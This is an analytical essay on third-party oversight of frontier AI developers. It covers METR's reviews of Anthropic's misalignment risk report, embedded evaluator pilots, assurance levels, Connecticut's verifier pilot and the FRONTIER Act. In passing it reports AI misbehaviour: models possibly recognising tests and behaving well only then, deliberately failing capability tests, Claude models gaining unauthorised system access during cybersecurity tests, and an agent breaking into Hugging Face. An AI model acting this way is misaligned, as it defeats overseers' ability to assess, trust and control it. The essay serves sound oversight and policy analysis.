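Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm without anyone noticing. Other claims concern the models' inclination to do harm. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of its behaviour. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from it is low.

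Anthropic also relies on safeguards such as monitoring what models do inside the company, limiting which systems they can reach and reviewing changes to the company's code. It thinks these measures would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it is less confident about misalignment that is both hidden and widespread. Its remaining claims are that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

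Anthropic considers hidden, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" based on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. It thinks each kind alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

That step depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment were 1 to 4 beforehand, and each kind of evidence halved them. If all four were independent, they would reduce the odds to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well during it, which would undermine several kinds of evidence at once. If three of the four shared this weakness and together counted as only one, the odds would be 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. Anthropic lists as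 a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Why METR agreed

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the overall risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and found Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards much less persuasive. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

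Limited capability can keep the risk low even when the other arguments are weak. A hypothetical model has a 20 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned. If it is, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe that year, and the safeguards would fail half the time. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor had a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause one, the risk would rise to 1 in 100, even though its alignment and the safeguards were no worse.

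A model's ability is also easier to test than its inclination, because a tester can watch the model fail at a task. But the model might fail on purpose, so METR's reason for agreeing depends partly on whether the model is aligned.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. Some of the report's evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An evaluator that only checked whether the report's conclusion followed from its evidence would have had to reject a conclusion that was probably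 true.

### What METR saw and what the public did not

METR called its October review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. For its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also interviewed staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions for its review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage.

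Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic, however, removed material from the public version of its own report. Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore overestimate the safeguards. METR's review reveals the direction of this error but not its size, and readers cannot check METR's interpretation of the missing examples. The criticism is easier to believe because METR published it under an agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review.

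For its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR got much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

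*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such redactions can hide. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

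In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gives six METR staff access to nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

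Sam Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, which will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The terms vary a good deal, even between evaluators at the same company.

| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | One section of Anthropic's report | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic could veto publication |
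| METR's team at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access close to that of the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people study for four months whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Apollo publishes its findings and can explain the limits of its access |
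| Transluce at OpenAI | A team studies for six weeks how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR and the interpretability company Goodfire also have agreements with OpenAI. All four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company's alignment tests are poor.

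Payment is less of a problem here than in other kinds of certification. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and office space. METR's general policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Unlike a notified body, these evaluators don't risk losing a fee if they reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they still need the company's permission to return.

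Transluce also has some protection against OpenAI quietly obstructing its work. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will also receive the unredacted report. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger limitation, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. The committee would learn of a serious problem with such a model, but Transluce could not warn the public.

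Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses four questions: whether training rewards attempts to undermine alignment or control, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they occur when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them. These questions cover more of a model's development than a test of the finished model does.

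Critics say that OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but does not think they have employee-level access, and Transluce says the same of its own pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

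Access to employees could matter a great deal. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly, but the FAA did not. An outsider who can speak only to approved staff is less likely to hear of such a result, and a worried employee may stay silent if someone from the company must be present.

### A scale for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A higher level does not mean that a company is safer, since a thorough audit can give auditors high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

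| Level | Typical time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, full safety cases, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
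| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 the paper's authors considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing assessments achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027, and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and others invested heavily in the methods needed. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system.

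The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An auditor who examines only the main public model may correctly find it safe but miss a riskier internal one. Someone may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed.

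The paper appeared before METR's October review, so placing the review on this scale is an inference. The review seems to fall below AAL-1. The reviewers read an internal safety argument, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but an AAL-2 auditor would also check most of it against direct evidence, and even an AAL-1 auditor would run some tests on the model. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the document, so they could find weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning but not discover whether the company had left something out.

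By the same criteria, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1 in length, though it included some of the documents and logs that belong to AAL-2. Apollo's four months come closer to AAL-2. METR's team at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. To reach AAL-3, it would also need a commitment of several years and the authority to examine whatever it chose.

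### The EU code of practice

In the European Union, developers are becoming less free to choose whether to invite evaluators. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

The code's safety and security chapter asks for tests by qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own tests. The tests must address each large-scale risk the code covers, including loss of human control. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, because it could use them to train the next model to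 pass the same tests.

A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, with respect to that risk, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

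METR's October review would probably not satisfy this part of the code, because the reviewers did not test a model. METR's separate tests of Anthropic's models come closer. The code and the autumn's agreements also differ in who reads the results. Under the code, companies send evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. This may make companies more willing to share sensitive evidence, but customers and insurers would not automatically see it.

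### The limits of embedded evaluation

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only such authority as Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

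Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges has a strong point here. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their regulator can issue orders, whereas METR can only publish its concerns or leave. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which has advertised the arrangement, but it would not stop a training run. The objection about METR's independence is less convincing as an account of what METR has done so far, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. Friendly evaluators could still be slow to suspect deliberate concealment, which is also what the lower assurance levels are worst at detecting.

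Few other organisations could do METR's work, and the code's exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. METR is already embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements of two leading developers. More evaluators would help only if they used different methods.

Evaluations also go out of date quickly. METR's review covered models as of 15 July and appeared 97 days later. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, it would have grown by roughly three-quarters in that time. An audit of a company's management might remain useful for a year, but a conclusion that depends on models' limited capability needs checking again with each stronger model. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions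 behind them no longer hold. A large gain in capability would be an obvious reason for METR's October conclusion to lapse.

In its March review, METR (2026) worried that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested weakened the evidence that the model was aligned. An evaluator could look for signs of this awareness in the model's visible reasoning, but that works only while the reasoning reliably reflects what the model is thinking.

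Even a capable evaluator depends on the developer to find the right records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Preparing material for METR to analyse led staff to notice the omission in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An evaluator who had received only the first selection could not easily have known that anything was missing.

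Better access would not solve every problem, because nobody has an established method for measuring how likely a powerful model is to undermine human control. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" or "verifying" safety. A boiler inspector could compare a corroded plate with a sound one, but METR has no agreed standard for how much monitoring or alignment evidence is enough. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can help develop one. Brundage and colleagues argue, in effect, that some of this evidence is legitimately secret, and Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions in November. Secrecy is easier to justify for training methods that rivals could copy than for examples of failed monitoring, unless those examples would show an attacker or a future model how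 to avoid detection.

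## Licensed verifiers: Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. Under a licensing system, a government would decide who is fit to examine AI developers, and it could require some developers to admit a licensed examiner. Connecticut will pilot a voluntary version from October 2027. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make examination compulsory for the largest developers. Both use the term independent verification organisations (IVOs) for the licensed bodies.

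### From regulatory markets to SB 813

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the basic idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum crash rate for driverless cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that miss the target. Officials can therefore oversee the regulators by measuring crashes, without knowing how to build a safe car.

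Companies would presumably prefer the most lenient verifier, so the scheme depends on the government noticing poor results. It can do that for car crashes, which are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict verifier keeps a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster at 1 per cent, and a lax one lets it rise to 2 per cent. The strict verifier's client would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 90 per cent for the lax verifier's client. A government that judged the two verifiers by results would usually see no difference.

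In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. Developers certified by a licensed body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This would give developers a reason to join, but some victims would lose the right to sue the developer.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, turned similar ideas into model legislation for states. Courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, though a claimant could try to rebut this. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill that failed, went further and made certification a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Critics objected that companies could choose their own certifier and pay it for protection from lawsuits.

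### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly passed its pilot twice in 2026. The first version was section 33 of *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). A few weeks later, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repealed and replaced that section. The new version is easy to miss because the second act is a long consumer protection law that also covers juice bars and mould removal. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions substantially similar, but they differ in a few ways.

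| | Repealed version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Ends | 30 June 2030 | 31 March 2031 |
| Minimum standards for verification | A memorandum of understanding between the state and each verifier sets them | Each verifier sets its own |

The last change gives verifiers more freedom. Without it, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection, which runs the pilot, would have agreed on minimum standards with each verifier. Now the department's best chance to object to a weak standard is when it reads the verifier's application.

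Under the statute, the verifiers assess models against "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and other harms. Each applicant proposes its own standards for the department to approve, so a verified model could break a state law that its verifier never considered. Summaries of the pilot also differ from the statute, and from each other, on what the verifiers will check. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), which describes the earlier bill, they ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. According to Fathom, they assess whether products meet safety standards set by the state.

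The department can approve at most five verifiers. Each applicant must list the risks it will check and, for each one, define an acceptable level, choose a metric, set a target, and explain how it will keep measuring after the model is deployed. It must also describe its audit methods, staff qualifications, governance and conflict-of-interest policies.

An applicant might propose to verify companion chatbots against the risk that they encourage self-harm. It could set the acceptable level at one harmful reply per 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide, and have clinicians read a random sample. By the rule of three, the clinicians would have to read 30,000 such conversations without finding a harmful reply to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot met the target. A small company may not have that many. The applicant could set an easier target, but the department would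 have to judge whether it was still strict enough to protect users.

Each verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it, and for suspending its verification if necessary. If the chatbot's developer began marketing it to teenagers, for example, the verifier would have to reassess it. The act does not set a deadline for the reassessment or require the developer to wait for it.

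The commissioner who heads the department may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval for any of five reasons:

- Its verification process is ineffective or misleading.
- It has broken the conditions of the pilot.
- It is not independent.
- A model it verified caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.
- Its continued participation is not in the public interest.

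The fourth reason applies Hadfield and Clark's idea of judging private regulators by results. It is also fair to verifiers, because even a good one will sometimes pass a model that later harms someone. But the department would need enough expertise to tell bad luck from bad methods, and it has to run the pilot "within available appropriations". (Another section of the same act moves up to $250,000 to the department for registering hotels and motels.)

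The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a University of Connecticut institute. That is only 15 months after the pilot starts, and the verifiers must first apply, win approval and find customers. The evaluators will probably learn more about how many companies joined than about whether verified models hurt fewer people.

### When a developer can show its verification in court

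Connecticut did not adopt the shield that helped make SB 813 controversial. A developer can use its verification as evidence only if a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the case concerns a risk that the state approved the verifier to check. If parents sued the companion chatbot's developer over their son's suicide, the developer could tell the jury that a verifier had checked the chatbot for this risk, and the jury would decide how much weight to give that.

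If the state's attorney general sued the same developer for deceptive advertising, the developer could not mention the verification at all. A verifier may check a model for data privacy harms, but if a user sued over leaked conversations, the suit would usually involve neither an injury nor damaged property, so the developer could not use the verification in its defence there either.

A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The last condition gives the verifier some power over a company that joined voluntarily.

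Companies gain little by joining the pilot, however. American defendants can often already present evidence that they followed good industry practice, so the Connecticut rule may do little more than make this certain. More companies might join if business customers or insurers began asking for verification.

### The FRONTIER Act's two examinations

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers by computing power, revenue and spending, and give the bigger ones more duties, rather than depend on rewards.

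| Developer | Threshold | Compulsory outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Yearly compliance audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

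A company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on a very capable model but earned only $40 million would therefore need no outside examiner. It would still have to publish a report when it released a model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This may become a problem as more efficient training lets companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

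A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed it, which is verification as ISO/IEC uses the term. If the developer promised in its framework to run one test before each release for whether the model helps with biological weapons, and ran that test, the auditor would report compliance even if one test was plainly too few.

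The IVO has to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which is closer to validation. Its job also covers models the company uses only internally, which Transluce cannot report on publicly under its agreement with OpenAI.

The auditor must be competent, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Unlike the auditor, an IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and who will do the work. It can subcontract specialised parts, such as tests for biological risks, but remains responsible for the result.

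The auditor and the IVO would both have a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. It could also impose confidentiality and security rules on an IVO, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access.

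An IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer therefore cannot veto the report or ask for changes before the government sees it, whereas Anthropic could with METR's October review.

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the corrections the IVO recommended.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
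3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report. Officials can see the full text.

If an IVO decides that new information or a more capable model invalidates an earlier conclusion, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days.

The bill does not make it illegal to reject an IVO's recommendations. A developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but it could apparently state its disagreement and release the model anyway. A European notified body, by contrast, can keep a medical device off the market. An IVO's main power is to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, which it must do within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use. The first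 order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Without such an emergency, the developer would mainly risk bad publicity and the report being used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO applies the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

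Counting benefits makes sense because no useful model is free of risk, but this test compares totals, so a developer can pass it without taking precautions that are worth their cost. In the insurance example, a $200 million precaution would have halved an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the model's expected benefits were $2 billion a year, it would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without that precaution. The more useful the model, the more risk the developer could leave in place. The Under Secretary will also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which might cover some of these precautions.

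The test would also be difficult to apply. An IVO would need to estimate the value of future medical discoveries or faster software development, and the developer would probably supply most of the forecasts. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo specialise in the risks. Two competent IVOs could agree on what a model can do and still reach opposite conclusions because one was more optimistic about its benefits.

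### How an IVO loses its licence

Connecticut's commissioner may revoke a verifier's approval. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of several faults, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence from the AI industry, or methods that technology has made obsolete.

An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified does not achieve acceptable risk mitigation. It can keep the licence if it identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a reason to record faults, but it might also encourage a cautious IVO to protect itself by recommending dozens of corrections, so that officials could not tell which ones mattered.

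The Under Secretary would not have to wait for an accident to find that an IVO had approved a dangerous model. Officials would, however, need to assess the model themselves or rely on another expert. Expert panels would advise on issuing and revoking licences, but the government could not tell whether IVOs were doing their job well if it delegated all of the assessment work.

The FRONTIER Act shields verifiers from lawsuits but not developers, whom SB 813 would have shielded. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The rule has a practical purpose, since a small research organisation might refuse the work if a lawsuit could bankrupt it. Such an organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster anyway, so the rule would hardly change victims' compensation. But an IVO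 that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation, not its money. The French courts that held TÜV Rheinland liable over PIP's implants could not have done so under a rule like this.

### The bill's prospects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its contents came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

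Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. OpenAI supports parts of it, including the outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had not previously backed a federal requirement of this kind. One benefit to developers is that the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on them for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside verification and incident reporting. Ordinary liability law and state laws protecting children would still apply. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive too, because it does not oblige developers to do anything.

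Some critics want the bill to do more. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add rules on containing models after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The six-monthly reports partly address this, but an IVO still depends on what the developer chose to record before the IVO arrived.

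Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. On 16 September the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for voting on a bipartisan AI proposal and suggested that a vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. In early December the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill for a vote next year.

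Compulsory assessments would not start as soon as the FRONTIER Act passed. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO, counted from when the first IVO with spare capacity was licensed. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and that licence was issued in January 2028, a very large developer could wait until January 2029 to hire one.

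### When the developer picks and pays

Weil's objection to hired verifiers, which led him to propose compulsory insurance instead, applies to the FRONTIER Act. A very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, so it chooses which one to hire and presumably pays it. The developer cannot make the compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year.

The market would also be small. If six developers qualified and three IVOs shared the work equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from assessments. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary, who must determine that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before licensing it. A strict reading of that requirement could exclude any full-time IVO, because all its income would come from AI developers' fees.

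Credit rating agencies had the same problem. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but by the mid-1970s the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched first, so researchers could compare the two. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while investors still paid Standard & Poor's, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

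The consequences were much worse for mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the agencies a great deal of business. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and a housing crash also contributed to the downgrades, so the fees alone do not explain them. The agencies could compare their ratings with decades of bond defaults, but an IVO would have no record of AI catastrophes to check its assessments against.

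### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India tested what happens when a company no longer picks or pays its auditor. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors and submit their reports every year. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system.

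In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor gained nothing by pleasing the factory. Technical staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often invented or adjusted numbers to satisfy their clients.

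Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly when they had been assigned to the factory, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. The factories' average emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator, cut theirs. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

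The experiment tested the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeated measurements. The comparison below includes all four.

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Random assignment | The developer, from up to five | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
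| Who pays? | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The act does not specify | The developer, whatever the result | Presumably the developer, under rules still to come |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for a random sample | Not routinely | Not routinely | Only if the Under Secretary orders it |
| What does the examiner gain or lose by accuracy? | Higher pay in the second year | It may lose approval for ineffective methods | No specific reward or penalty | It must lose its licence for serious failures |

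Neither scheme has random assignment or central payment. The IVO rules come closest to Gujarat's repeated measurements, because the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But an IVO that expects a check only after something looks wrong has less reason to be careful than an auditor who knows that any reading might be rechecked.

### How much carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors measured smoke, so someone else could repeat the measurement with the same instrument and get a comparable number. Some of an IVO's work can be checked in the same way. A second team could rerun a sample of its tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or reread a sample of the logs in which the IVO found no sign of sabotage. Such checks would suit Connecticut's companion chatbots very well, because a second group of clinicians could read the same conversations.

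An IVO's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks would be much harder to check. If a second IVO disagreed, officials could not look up which one was wrong. An IVO therefore could not be paid for the accuracy of that judgement, though it could still earn more for test results that others reproduced.

Gujarat's regulator could also close factories down. Honest reports reduced pollution partly because the worst offenders expected punishment. Under the FRONTIER Act, an honest report of a serious but not imminent risk leads to publication and a written reply, so even truthful IVOs might change developers' behaviour less than honest reports changed the factories'.

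Random assignment is practical with 473 factories and many interchangeable auditors, but with a handful of developers and perhaps three IVOs, the best team for testing biological risks might never be assigned to the developer whose models most need that testing. Officials could instead assign IVOs by expertise and rotate them every few years. Assignment would not remove social ties like those METR has disclosed, so the rules would also have to bar evaluators from examining a friend's employer.

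These are reasons to adapt the Gujarat system rather than let developers choose and pay their own IVOs. The FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect yearly fees from large developers to run its register. The department could collect the cost of assessments in the same way and pay the IVOs itself. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar arrangement, in which a public board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.
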